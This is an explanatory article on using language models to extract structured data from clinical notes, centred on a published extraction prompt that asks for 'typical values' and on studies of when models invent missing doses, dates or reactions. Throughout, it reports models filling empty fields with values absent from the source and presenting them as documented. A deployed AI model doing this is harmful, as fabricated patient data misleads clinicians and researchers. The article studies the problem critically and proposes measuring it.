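# When prompts tell language models to add typical values to data extracted from clinical notes

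## How notes become data, and what a missing value means

Hospitals and researchers use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn the free text that doctors and nurses write about patients into rows of data. Suppose a nurse writes that a patient received potassium chloride, a drug that replaces lost potassium, but leaves out the dose. The model still enters 20 mEq (milliequivalents, the usual unit for potassium) in the dose column. That may be a common dose at the hospital, and it may even be the dose this patient got, but nothing in the row shows that the number didn't come from the note. A pharmacist or researcher would assume the nurse wrote it down.

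### Notes and tables

An electronic health record contains clinical notes and structured tables. The notes are prose, such as nursing notes, doctors' progress notes, and the discharge summary a doctor writes when the patient leaves. The tables store information such as laboratory results and prescriptions in rows and columns. Information moves between the two in both directions. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset for checking notes against tables, describes a doctor who looks up test results in the tables, decides on a diagnosis and treatment plan, and writes both into a note that staff later use to update the tables. Mistakes spread the same way when busy staff import the wrong medication list or paste in outdated text. The dataset's labels therefore record only whether a note and a table agree, not which is correct.

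Much of the research on this subject uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. It includes notes and tables for 38,597 adult patients, with identifying details removed (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*).

Extraction is useful because much of what clinicians know about a patient is never entered in structured tables. The nearest structured substitute for a written diagnosis is a billing code, but *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with these codes: institutions assign them inconsistently, secondary diagnoses are often missing, and during a hospital stay the codes may lag behind the treatment. A doctor judging a prognosis wants the full list of a patient's other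 illnesses, and a researcher may want to find every patient who had both diabetes and kidney failure. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026), a radiation-oncology team used a model to fill in the standard forms on which a clinical study collects data about each participant. Manual entry also produces errors, and when the team checked the entries that staff had made in routine work, about 7.5% were wrong.

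### What goes into an extraction prompt and what comes out

An extraction prompt gives a language model instructions and examples for turning a note into entities and values. An entity is an item named in the note that can go into a dataset, such as a drug, a test, a vital sign or a procedure. A value is a detail attached to an entity, such as a dose, a result, a unit, a body site or a time. In "WBC 10.0", the white blood cell count is the entity and 10.0 is its value. "Vancomycin was started" names an entity, an antibiotic, but gives no value for it. Both examples come from EHRCon, whose annotators labelled 4,101 entities in 105 MIMIC-III notes. About 27% of those entities had no value that an extraction program could copy.

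The gap is wider for drugs. Dandala, Joopudi and colleagues (2020), in *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance*, used 505 MIMIC-III discharge summaries in which annotators had linked each drug mention to its strength (5 mg, for instance) and its dosage (one tablet). The summaries contain 26,800 drug mentions, 10,946 links to a strength and 6,920 links to a dosage. At least a third of the mentions therefore have neither, and more if some have both. Some of those drugs will have a dose elsewhere in the same summary, so the share with no dose anywhere is probably lower, but drug mentions without a dose attached are still common in the text a model processes.

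The prompts can be elaborate. For the breast cancer study reported in *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records* (2025), two oncologists and an IT specialist wrote a prompt that requested eight variables and gave the format expected for each. They added a dictionary of breast cancer terms, made-up examples of right and wrong extractions, and one fully annotated patient. They included the examples partly to stop the model from extracting too much.

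The model returns a record with a fixed set of fields. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, had models fill in 17 flags about each hospital stay (such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury and whether anyone documented a risk of falls) and choose the reason for admission from 47 tags. A program then checked every record and set aside any with a missing field or an answer outside the permitted set. These checks are useful, but they cover only the form of an answer, so a dose of 20 mEq passes as a number with a valid unit whether or not the nurse wrote it.

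### One note, five kinds of entry

Here is an invented note of three lines:

> Hip surgery 3 March. Postoperative day 3: temperature 38.4 °C.
> No rash.
> Potassium chloride given IV.

| Field | Entry | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | Stated value | Line 1 |
| Date of that temperature | 6 March | Inferred value | Date of surgery plus three days |
| Rash | Absent | Finding stated to be absent | Line 2 |
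| Potassium chloride, dose | (empty) | Not documented | The note is silent |
| The same dose, in a statistician's completed copy | 20 mEq | Imputed value | Doses recorded for other patients |

A stated value appears in the note for that entity. An inferred value is missing from the note but supported by other facts about the same patient. The date in the table is a safe inference, and Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, told their annotators to infer such dates by finding the date of surgery and counting forward. A looser inference under the same annotation rules is to use the date of a nursing note when it gives no time for an event. One could also plausibly infer from line 3 that the patient's potassium was low, though doctors also give potassium to prevent a shortage. The dose can't be inferred from these three lines. An imputed value fills that gap from other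 patients' data, so the twenty milliequivalents is a fact about those patients.

"No rash" is a finding, since it means somebody looked at the skin, but it looks like missing information and so needs separate handling. "Not documented" means the note doesn't mention a rash, so a reader can't tell whether anybody looked. Murin calls these active and passive absence and gives the models a separate answer for each, "no" and "not documented".

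Models do not reliably distinguish between a condition that a note denies and one it doesn't mention. Murin wrote three prompts that asked for the same fields in different words and ran them with the same small model on 6,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Across the 17 flags, the prompts produced 24,523 disagreements. In 68.6% of these, one prompt yielded "no" and another "not documented", while contradictions between "yes" and "no" made up 1.9%. The study had no human labels, so these figures show how unstable the answers were but not which were right. Still, if rewording a prompt can change "not documented" to "no", a dataset built with a single prompt contains an unknown number of denials that no clinician made.

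Many datasets don't distinguish between a condition the patient doesn't have and one the note doesn't mention. Annotators for Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, marked each of 29 conditions as present or absent in a note, with no separate label for conditions that weren't mentioned. This is reasonable for a list of diagnoses, since doctors rarely write down every disease a patient lacks. It doesn't work for doses, because a patient who received potassium chloride must have received some amount of it, so recording a missing dose as zero would be wrong.

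"Not documented" describes the note and gives little indication of why the value is missing. The dose in the example certainly existed and may be recorded in the hospital's prescription table. A missing cholesterol result may never have existed, because no doctor ordered the test. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a code list for such cases called *data-absent-reason*. Its code "unknown" is for a value that should exist but isn't known, which fits the potassium dose well. HL7's *SDOH Clinical Care* includes further codes from the list, among them "not asked", "asked but declined" and "masked", the last for information withheld for privacy or security. A note that omits a value seldom gives grounds for choosing among these codes, and an extraction program that has seen only the note should not present a reason as if it were known.

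### Imputation as statisticians use it

Filling gaps from other patients' data is an accepted and well-studied practice. Analysts of health records often need it because, as Lee, Tilling and colleagues (2021) point out in *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies*, hospitals collect these data for care, not research. Dropping every patient with a gap shrinks the study and may bias its results. Imputation puts a plausible value in each gap so that the analysis can include every patient.

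The crudest way to fill in missing blood pressures is to give every patient without one the average of the recorded values. Austin, White and colleagues (2021) object to this on several grounds in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*. The most relevant here is that the analysis then treats each filled-in value as known with certainty, just like a measured one.

Multiple imputation is the usual remedy. To impute potassium doses, an analyst would use the patients with recorded doses to fit a regression that predicts dose from other variables, perhaps blood potassium, kidney function and body weight. The software then shifts the fitted coefficients at random to reflect their uncertainty, and uses the shifted model to draw a plausible dose for each patient who lacks one. It does the same in turn for every other variable with gaps, and cycles through them all, typically 5 to 20 times, to produce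 one completed dataset. It repeats the whole procedure from the start until there are *M* completed datasets, where *M* is now often between 20 and 100. The patient in the example might have 20 mEq in one dataset, 40 in the next and 10 in another.

The analyst runs the same analysis on every dataset and averages the *M* results. The uncertainty of that average comes from a formula known as Rubin's rules, after the statistician Donald Rubin:

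total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

*W* is the ordinary sampling variance of the result, averaged over the datasets. *B* is the variance of the result between datasets, and it grows as the imputed values become more uncertain. If an estimate of the average dose has *M* = 20, *W* = 4 and *B* = 2, the total variance is 4 + 1.05 × 2 = 6.1, so the standard error is about 2.5. An analyst who mistook the imputed doses for real ones would have reported about 2.0. With only one filled-in value per patient, an analyst cannot calculate *B* and so cannot recover the extra uncertainty.

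The practice also involves disclosure. Lee and colleagues ask researchers to decide how they will treat missing data before they analyse them, to write down the imputation method and the variables it uses, and to report how much was missing along with the results. Mainzer, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2024) reviewed observational studies in *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* and found that actual papers fall short of this. Still, even a badly reported imputation starts from a dataset in which the gaps are visible, and it is used to estimate something about a group, such as an average or the effect of a treatment, rather than to learn what a particular patient received.

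### An estimate in a field meant for reports

People use extracted data to find out what a document contains, so extraction should report only that. If a clinical note gives no dose, the correct output is "not documented", even when the dose would be easy to guess.

Language models sometimes add details that are missing from a note. While building a system to go with EHRCon, Kwon and colleagues had models copy details from notes into small tables, and found units in the output that appeared nowhere in the notes. They say this happened frequently, but give no rate in their main account. To address it, they added a step in which the model compares each table with the note again. They had not asked the models for typical units in that system. In a prompt published in 2026, Kwon and colleagues explicitly ask for them, using potassium chloride as the example.

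If a model answers such a request with 20 mEq, the number resembles an imputed value but does not convey its uncertainty, because the model gives one value where an analyst would have imputed twenty or more. If 20 mEq is just the most common dose in the database, it also does not reflect this patient's blood potassium or kidney function, which a proper imputation model would have used. The extracted row may also be the first structured version of the nurse's note. In that case, no earlier table has that cell empty, so a statistician who would have imputed the dose carefully cannot see that it was missing.

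## A published prompt that asks for typical values

The prompt with the potassium chloride example belongs to EHR-INSPECTOR, a system that Kwon and colleagues built to check clinical notes against structured tables. EHR-INSPECTOR uses a language model to find the entities in a note that should also appear in the tables, then looks each one up and labels it consistent or inconsistent. If a nurse's note gives a temperature of 101 and the tables have no such reading, the label should be "inconsistent". The paper came out in May 2026, and the wording discussed here is from the November 2026 revision.

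To test the system, the team annotated 105 MIMIC-III notes: 38 discharge summaries, 33 physicians' notes and 34 nursing notes. The dataset, EHR-ReasonCon, has 8,042 entities, or about 77 per note. (Kwon and colleagues give 8,048 in an abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference.) The annotators labelled 5,847 entities consistent and 2,195 inconsistent. Under their rules, an entity is inconsistent if the tables have no record of it or if even one detail conflicts, so one wrong dose in the data extracted from the note is enough to turn a correct label into an incorrect one. In 81.7% of the inconsistent entities, the problem was in a single column. In nursing notes, the most common problem was a wrong value, such as a dose or a vital sign.

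### What the extraction step receives

Extraction is the second of four steps. In the first, a model splits the note into segments by topic and picks out the dates that other dates depend on, such as the day of surgery. In the third, a model is given another prompt and discards entities that belong to the patient's past or to future plans. The last step compares the remaining entities with the tables.

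The tables can hold more than 14,000 different items, such as "Potassium Chloride" or "Temperature Fahrenheit". That is too many to list in one prompt, so Kwon and colleagues extract entities in two passes. In the first, the model looks for items that already appear in the patient's tables. In the second, it searches the other items through a hierarchy of categories to find those that staff wrote in the note but never entered in a table.

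The typical values come in during the first pass, when the model receives three inputs:

- *x*, one segment of the note
- *L*(*P*), the items recorded in the tables of patient *P*
- TopV(*l*), the *K* most frequent values of each item *l* in *L*(*P*)

A program builds TopV(*l*) by counting how often each value occurs for item *l* in the structured tables of the whole MIMIC-III database and keeping the *K* most frequent values. *K* is 10 for a tool that shows the same kind of list in a later step. Kwon and colleagues compute these lists once and reuse them for every patient. A typical-value list is a list of this kind supplied in a prompt.

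The paper's main text describes typical values as an "auxiliary signal" that helps the model interpret what an item means and what type of value it takes. If the most frequent values for "SBP" are 110, 120 and 130, they show that the item is a number and not a category or a phrase. This is useful because item names are often ambiguous. For example, "T: 97" in a note could refer to "Skin Temperature" or "Temperature Fahrenheit". Typical values like "warm" and "cool" for skin temperature make it easy to choose "Temperature Fahrenheit".

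The prompt doesn't include the patient's own doses, even though the hospital probably has them, since potassium chloride is on the patient's item list only because the patient's tables contain a record of it. The doses are probably left out because the system is supposed to compare two separate accounts of the same event. If the prompt included the table's dose, the model could copy it into the extracted entry, and the comparison would then succeed regardless of what the nurse had written. Typical values pose a smaller risk of the same kind, because a common dose will often happen to match the one in the table.

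According to the main text, the first pass produces a set of entity names, but the prompt also requires the model to print each entity's line number, its wording in the note, a value in square brackets, and the corresponding table items. The results of the two passes are then merged and sent to the later steps, where the values appear again.

### The wording of the prompt

Under the instruction at the top of the extraction prompt, the model should use the typical-value list as an "answer key" and extract an entity from the note if it has "statistical or semantic similarity" to something on the list. The model should also attach to each entity the representative values "that most frequently co-occur across many patient records". The prompt's examples of these values are doses, measurements and their units, and procedure sites.

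Read literally, the third part means the values come from other patients. It doesn't tell the model to look for the value in the note, and it has no condition such as "if the note gives one". The phrase "answer key" supports this reading, since people use an answer key to look up the right answers.

Kwon and colleagues may well have meant something milder. The examples in the sentence are all kinds of value, so perhaps the model is supposed to extract the kinds of detail that usually accompany an entity, such as a dose for a drug or a site for a procedure. The frequency counts would then indicate which details to look for in the note. A colleague who knew the project would probably understand the sentence this way, but the language model has only the prompt as context.

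The prompt then gives an explanation that uses potassium chloride, with the values 2, 7, 10, 5, 8, 50 and 4. Its three remarks are that Patient A's record mentions potassium chloride, that these are the numbers most often recorded with it across the database, and that the health record therefore contains numeric values or doses for this drug. The third remark fits the paper's main text, because its only conclusion from the list is that a number belongs here. The second remark's label, "Associated value extraction", is less helpful, because the output format a few lines later has a slot called "associated value". A model that connects the two labels would put a number from the list in that slot.

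The listed numbers have no units, although the instruction mentions units. The tables that EHR-INSPECTOR searches have separate columns for a prescribed dose, an infused amount and an infusion rate, each with its own column for the unit, so a 10 without a unit could be any of the three. If a model wrote "10 mEq", it would be adding the unit from general knowledge as well. The seven numbers also don't show which doses are common in practice, because Kwon and colleagues replaced the example data throughout the paper with fictional values to protect patients' privacy. The prompt they ran may therefore differ slightly from the printed one.

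The prompt ends with a worked example that follows a different rule from the instruction. The first line of the example's two-line note records that staff started intravenous fluids, and the second gives vital signs, including "T: 97". The prompt lists the correct output as an entry for intravenous fluids with empty brackets and an entry for T with the value 97. The stated rationale is that 97 is the number written next to "T" in the note. So the model should copy any value in the note and apparently leave the brackets empty if there is none.

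This is the desirable behaviour, but the example could show it more clearly. The empty brackets belong to an item called "IV site 1", which is missing from the typical-value list printed with the example. (So is "Temperature Fahrenheit", although the rationale refers to it as being on the list.) The list does show that some items have no typical values, since the entry for abdominal X-rays is blank. The brackets could therefore be empty either because the note gave no value or because the list had none. The example doesn't cover the most important case, where an item has plenty of typical values but the note gives none.

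The example's output also has no entry for a drug dose, not even a blank one. The second line of the note gives a dose of 0.06 for Levophed, a brand of norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure. The output omits both this dose and the blood pressure, and the prompt doesn't explain why.

The list has an item called "Temperature Site", with values such as "oral" and "rectal", but the note gives a temperature without saying where the nurse took it. A model that freely added typical values might have added "oral" here. The printed output doesn't, which counts in the example's favour.

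### What a model might do with these signals

The table below applies each signal to two invented lines from a nursing note, one without a dose and one with a dose of 40 mEq. Each entry is what a model would output if it followed only that signal.

| Signal | Source of the value | "Potassium chloride given IV" | "Potassium chloride 40 mEq IV" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to attach the most frequent values | Typical-value list | One or more listed numbers, such as 10 | Listed numbers, either with 40 mEq or in place of it |
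| Closing remark of the potassium chloride explanation | Note; the list shows only that a number belongs here | (empty) | 40 mEq |
| Worked example | Note | (empty) | 40 mEq |

If a model enters 10 for the first line, it fabricates a value, meaning that it presents a value as the patient's own without any support in the patient's note. This error would be hard to spot because a single 10 looks like an ordinary dose. A model that followed the instruction to the letter would make a more obvious error. The output format puts each value of an entity on a separate line, so the model would list potassium chloride seven times with seven different numbers, and anyone looking at the output would notice.

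The format also has no place to record where a value came from. Each entry begins with a line number, but this is the line where the entity appears. An entry that combines line 3, potassium chloride and 10 makes it look as if line 3 contains the 10.

Two of the three signals favour leaving the dose empty, and one of them is a worked example, which shows the model the form of output to imitate. Models may well follow the example most of the time. But the instruction to add typical values is explicit and the prompt never withdraws it, so we can't assume that they always do. The paper doesn't report how often models attached typical values. Kwon and colleagues ran the system with four models, all from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine. These could easily differ in how they handle the conflict, and newer models could differ again.

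### Where an added dose would go

If the model added the value 10 to "Potassium chloride given IV" and the patient's prescription table showed 20 mEq, the prompts that follow would determine what happened to the 10.

The second extraction pass would not correct the dose, because its prompt includes the entities the model has already extracted, with their values, and instructs the model not to extract them again.

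This second prompt is nonetheless good evidence of what Kwon and colleagues intended. It contains only the names of items to look for, with no typical values. In its example, a doctor has prescribed lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and the note gives no dose. The list of already extracted entities includes lisinopril with the value left blank. The potassium chloride case differs only in the drug, so Kwon and colleagues evidently expected the first pass to leave the dose empty. An earlier prompt in the same pass, which has the model choose the relevant categories, also includes the instruction "No inference."

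The next step, called scope filtering, has the strictest wording in the system. The model must rely "only on the information explicitly stated in the note". It must not use prior medical knowledge, assumptions or general practices, and any answer based on them is invalid. A usual dose of potassium chloride would be an example of a general practice. However, the model applies these rules to ten questions about the entity, such as whether it is part of the past medical history or merely a plan for the future. None of the questions is about whether the entity's value is in the note. Potassium chloride that a nurse gave during the current stay passes the filter, and its value of 10 would be kept.

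The extracted value, 10, then goes into the prompt that the model uses to decide how to search the tables. This prompt also includes the entity, the likely time of the event and the note itself. The value appears in a field called "Related information", so the model would see a dose of 10 next to a note that doesn't mention any dose.

Much depends on which search the model chooses. One tool retrieves all records of an item within a period, and would return the row with 20 mEq. Another also filters by value. If the model searched for potassium chloride with a value of 10, it would get nothing back, even though the tables contain a record of the drug. It could still try a broader search, but models often don't. Kwon and colleagues examined 100 errors from each of their four models and found that the most frequent kind, for every model, was to reach a conclusion before collecting enough evidence.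 (The model can also call a tool that lists an item's most frequent values across all patients, so typical values are available to it here a second time.)

As a safeguard, the last prompt tells the model to judge consistency only on what the note explicitly states and to disregard "any values, interpretations, or details not mentioned in the note". If the model has found the right row and follows this rule, the invented dose does not affect the verdict. The note and the table both record that the patient received potassium chloride, so they are consistent.

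But the safeguard works only if the model detects that the 10 is missing from the note, after an earlier prompt presented it as information about the entity. Otherwise, the model may report that the table contradicts the note, and someone at the hospital could spend time on a discrepancy that the system created. The rule also can't recover a row that a badly chosen search missed. It applies only to the verdict, so the 10 would stay in the extracted entry. For each verdict, the model must cite the table rows it used as evidence, but it doesn't have to cite the passage of the note that contains the value.

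If the table had shown 10 instead of 20, the label would have been "consistent" whether or not the model followed the rule, and the table would have appeared to confirm the invented dose. This could happen fairly often if models attach typical values at all, because the values on the list are by definition the most common ones in the tables.

Kwon and colleagues built EHR-INSPECTOR for research on de-identified records, not for filling in charts, and its final output is a set of labels with reasons rather than a list of doses. The examples in its extraction prompts take their values from notes, and its verification prompt tells the model to disregard values that aren't in the note. The risk is greater if someone uses the first extraction prompt on its own, say to build a dataset of the drugs that patients received. The attached values would then be the final output, and no later prompt would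 tell a model to disregard the ones that aren't in the note.

### What the ablations measured

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much the results change. Kwon and colleagues ran their ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 22 of the 105 notes. They had also used these notes to develop the system, so the full version may have performed somewhat better on them than it would on new notes.

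Their main measure is F1, which combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of annotated entities that the system labelled correctly, and precision is the share of the entities it found that it labelled correctly. The scores below use the more lenient of two sets of rules, under which a second language model also accepts a label that differs from the annotators' if it judges the reasoning to be sound.

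| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.36 | 72.31 | 74.75 |
| Extraction method from CheckEHR | 70.71 | 64.35 | 67.27 |
| Extraction by three smaller biomedical models | 72.24 | 64.99 | 68.35 |
| Extraction by MedGemma, trained on annotated notes | 52.64 | 79.21 | 63.20 |
| No scope filtering | 79.95 | 62.92 | 70.04 |
| No tools for exploring the database and its typical values | 77.41 | 71.70 | 74.45 |
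| No tools for matching entities to table items | 79.00 | 73.23 | 76.00 |

CheckEHR is the older system that Kwon and colleagues built in 2024 to go with EHRCon. Replacing the new extraction method with CheckEHR's lowered F1 by about 7.5 points, and by about the same amount under the stricter rules. This is good evidence for the new method as a whole but little evidence about typical values, because the replacement removed several things at once: the list of items in the patient's tables, the typical values for those items, the second pass through the categories, and the wording of the prompts. The item list alone could plausibly account for much of the gain, since it gives the model specific items to look for.

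The experiment without the database-exploration tools removed two tools that the model can use during verification, one that shows an item's most frequent values and one that shows how the tables organise their categories. F1 fell by only 0.30 points. The typical-value list stayed in the extraction prompt, so this experiment does not measure the list's effect.

A difference that small is probably noise. Kwon and colleagues ran the full system three times on the same 22 notes and had the judge score each run three times. They report results separately for each of the three types of note. A simple average over the types gives F1 scores of about 75.0, 73.4 and 73.3 for the three runs, so the unchanged system's score varied by more than five times the effect of removing the tools. Without the tools, recall rose from 75.59 to 77.31 on discharge summaries but fell from 82.06 to 80.65 on physicians'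 notes.

F1 rose to 76.00 without the tools for matching entities to table items, so the tools seem to have been a slight hindrance. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people need such tools to narrow their search of a large table, but a model that can process a lot of text at once does not, and the extra options may lead it to stop too early. Similarly, a model may not need typical values to recognise an item's type, since modern models can already identify blood pressure as numeric. The list of typical values may still help with the unusual item names found in hospital databases, but none of the ablations removes only the list from the extraction prompt.

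The error analysis doesn't settle the matter either. Kwon and colleagues sorted the sampled errors into five types: premature conclusions, misuse of tools, mistakes about time, mistakes about medicine, and failures to keep track of earlier checks. None of these types is specific to values that the model added during extraction. If an invented dose had led to a fruitless search and then to a wrong label, they would most likely have counted the error as a premature conclusion or a misuse of tools. The paper's stated limitations are the small number of notes, the reliance on preprocessed MIMIC data, and the use of a language model as judge.

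The missing figure would be fairly easy to obtain. Kwon and colleagues have put their code on GitHub, and researchers who complete PhysioNet's approval process can download the dataset. They could run the first extraction pass with and without the sentence about attaching values, then count the values in each output that don't appear in the notes. The whole pipeline costs about $2.50 per note with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a full run on all 105 notes would cost roughly $260, and the extraction step alone would cost less.

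## How a model fills a field the note leaves empty

A language model produces its output one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt, the output so far and what it learned in training. Suppose a model running the prompt that Kwon and colleagues published has reached the line "Potassium chloride given IV" and has just written the drug's name and an opening bracket. If the next token is a digit rather than a closing bracket, the model has fabricated a dose instead of leaving it empty.

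Five things can make a model more likely to enter a number that the note doesn't contain: an instruction to supply a value, a list of typical values in the prompt, a worked example that contains a value, an output format that doesn't allow "not documented", and the doses in the model's training data. Several can act at once, and the finished row doesn't show which were responsible. Researchers have measured some of these effects well, but mostly on material other than clinical notes.

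### An instruction to supply a value

In the simplest case, the model fills the field because the prompt tells it to. For example, the note gives no dose for potassium chloride, the prompt says to add a typical one, and the model writes 10.

*SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for turning images into structured data, includes an instruction similar to the one in Kwon and colleagues' prompt. If a model can't find a required field in the image, it should use the form's default value if there is one, and otherwise the first entry on the list of permitted answers. In a text field it should write "#". It may return null, the usual code for an empty field, only if the form explicitly allows it.

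These rules are reasonable for testing whether the output has the right structure, but they would do harm if applied to clinical notes. Suppose a form listed the routes for a drug as "oral", "intravenous" and "intramuscular", in that order. A model that followed the rules would enter "oral" whenever a note didn't mention the route. Unlike "#", which is obviously a placeholder, that entry would look like one taken from the note.

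There seems to be no published figure for how often models follow such an instruction when they extract clinical data. The nearest evidence comes from a test of the opposite instruction. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked models how the public had reacted to social media posts, without showing them the replies. In prose answers, an instruction not to infer sentiment reduced invented reactions from 39% to 4%. An instruction to invent values could plausibly have a large effect too.

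Most of the studies below count values that models invented without being asked to, and in some studies the prompt included an instruction not to. A model that seldom invents a dose under those conditions might still supply one whenever it is asked to, so a low rate in these studies is little evidence that the rate would be low with the published prompt.

### Copying from the prompt

A list of typical values can influence the output even if nothing tells the model to use it, because language models readily continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the text. After writing "Potassium chloride" and an opening bracket, the model might write 2, the first number on the published prompt's list for that drug. If it wrote 7, the next number, that would be stronger evidence that it was drawing on the list. Hospitals usually give adults potassium chloride in multiples of 10 mEq, so a model relying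 on general knowledge would be unlikely to choose 7.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) examines this tendency outside medicine. Its prompts showed some combinations of items and asked for one that was missing. A model could either copy the closest combination shown or build the one requested. Some models mostly copied, others mostly built the right answer, and the rest fell in between.

Blocking the model's access to one part of the prompt at a time also showed which part controlled the answer. In the Pythia models, which mostly copied, blocking the closest example had about twice the effect of blocking the requested item. In the models that copied little, blocking the requested item had several times more effect than blocking the closest example. Deleting the closest example also made copying less likely, while deleting unrelated lines made little difference. If this carries over to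 extraction, the risk comes mainly from the list entry for the drug in question, not from the length of the list.

In these experiments, though, the prompt always contained what the model needed for the right answer. A note without a dose contains no competing number, and the only correct alternative is to write nothing. Copying might be more common in that situation, but the experiments did not test it.

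A model can copy a value from a worked example in the same way. The example note in the published prompt includes "0.06 levophed". Suppose the real note says only "Levophed continued overnight". The model might enter 0.06 because that number appears beside the same drug name in the example. This dose would not even be typical, since Kwon and colleagues used fictional values in their printed examples.

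*Evaluating LLM Abilities to Understand Tabular Electronic Health Records* (2025) provides some evidence from patient data. The study converted patients' structured records into text and gave models one to three worked examples. Examples that resembled the question helped the model find the relevant information, especially numbers. Randomly chosen examples tended to direct it to irrelevant features and led to answers that the record didn't support. In a second task, the model judged whether a patient's record was relevant to a query, and extra examples seemed to make its answer depend on the one given in the example. This is close to leakage, although it involved a relevance judgment rather than a dose.

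EHR-INSPECTOR's extraction prompt uses one fixed example for every note, so the example will often be a poor match for the note. But models can copy blanks as well as numbers, so the entry with empty brackets in that example may encourage a model to leave other brackets empty.

### A format with no room for "not documented"

Software that processes a model's output usually requires a fixed structure. The most common is JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and a schema specifies which fields must be there and what each may contain. Many systems enforce the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate the schema at each step. Suppose the schema has a required field called "dose" that accepts only a number. After writing the field's name, the model has to continue with a number. Even if "not documented" was the most probable continuation, the model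 writes the most likely number instead, perhaps 20.

Usman's main experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Each of 40 social media posts came with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, so nobody could know what people thought of it. Thirteen models answered the same question in prose, in a form that offered "insufficient evidence" or null for every field, and in a form that required an answer.

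| Model | Invented an answer in prose | In a form with a way out | In a form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction when it had another option, but always did when it had none. All nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) also invented one every time an answer was required. Haiku scored zero because it refused all 40 times and wrote an explanation in prose instead of filling in the form, which a hospital's software would treat as a crash.

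Allowing models to answer "insufficient evidence" did not help most of the smaller ones. Usman ran five of these with constrained decoding that permitted the answer. In about 200 trials, they never gave it for the three fields describing the public's reaction. They gave it 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was, so they were able to produce the phrase.

Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. Usman gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list, and it invented one in all 20 tickets. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that no quote was available. A numeric dose field, like the list of moods, has no space for a caveat. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

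Usman expects models to behave the same way with medical records but did not test this. The rates would probably be different for medical records, because they differed even between posts and tickets. Sonnet invented reactions to 90% of the posts, but with the tickets it refused to complete the form for every untranscribed call.

Some clinical systems do have required fields. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (Brens, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts notes into FHIR, HL7's standard format for exchanging health data. Its schema requires at least one dosage instruction for every prescribed drug. If the output fails a validity check, the system sends the errors back to the model for up to three rounds of repair. When a note mentions a prescription without a dose, the model has poor choices: it can omit the drug, write a dosage instruction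 without an amount, or make up a dose. One of the paper's measures counts how many required fields the model has filled with valid codes, so a gap lowers the score.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system in Taiwan that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, to draft nurses' end-of-shift handover documents. All the prompts told the model to use only the data provided and not to introduce new values, but it sometimes produced a body temperature that wasn't in the record, and the team stopped using it to structure vital signs. The vital signs prompt listed eight items to extract, including temperature, but didn't specify what to write if the information was unavailable, although six other prompts did, such as those for surgical records and wounds. That omission may have contributed to the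 error, but the team didn't test this and doesn't report how often the error occurred.

The way questions are put to a model can also affect whether it answers "not documented". One of Murin's three prompts was a questionnaire with a separate question for each field. On the 150 notes used for development, its answers differed from those of the other two prompts in clusters. In Murin's example of a cluster, the questionnaire produced "no" for cognitive impairment where the other prompts produced "not documented". Automated rewriting of the questionnaire reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

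### A usual value learned in training

The medical text used to train a model contains many drug names followed by doses. "Potassium chloride" often comes before 20 or 40 mEq, so the model might add one of those doses even if the prompt contains no list, example or required field. It might also add other details, such as "twice a day" after "discharged on metoprolol" (a drug for high blood pressure), because many patients take metoprolol that often.

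Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of addition in *CliniCIRCA*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro break 52 MIMIC-III discharge summaries into 15,891 short statements. The prompt had no typical values and no field for a dose or frequency, and it told the model to extract only what the note explicitly stated. Annotators working with two psychiatric clinicians then checked every statement. In some of the errors they found, the model had added "twice a day" or "twice daily" to a drug although the note gave no dosing.

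Such errors were rare. Apart from mistakes about timing, the annotators found 21 errors, or 0.13% of the statements, and classed only seven as hallucinations. But most statements gave the model no opportunity to make this mistake, so the percentage understates how often the model makes it when it can. A more informative rate would divide the number of added details by the number of drugs for which the note omitted them.

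In a second step, the model had to label each statement with a date or with one of two labels for undated events, "before admission" and "indeterminate". In 175 cases it supplied a date that the annotators judged the note didn't support, and 151 of these concerned drugs patients were already taking before admission. There were about eight times as many of these unsupported dates as non-timing errors of all kinds. Having a slot for a date may have encouraged the model to supply one, but dates are also harder to get right, and the line between "before admission" and "around the day of admission" is partly a matter of judgement.

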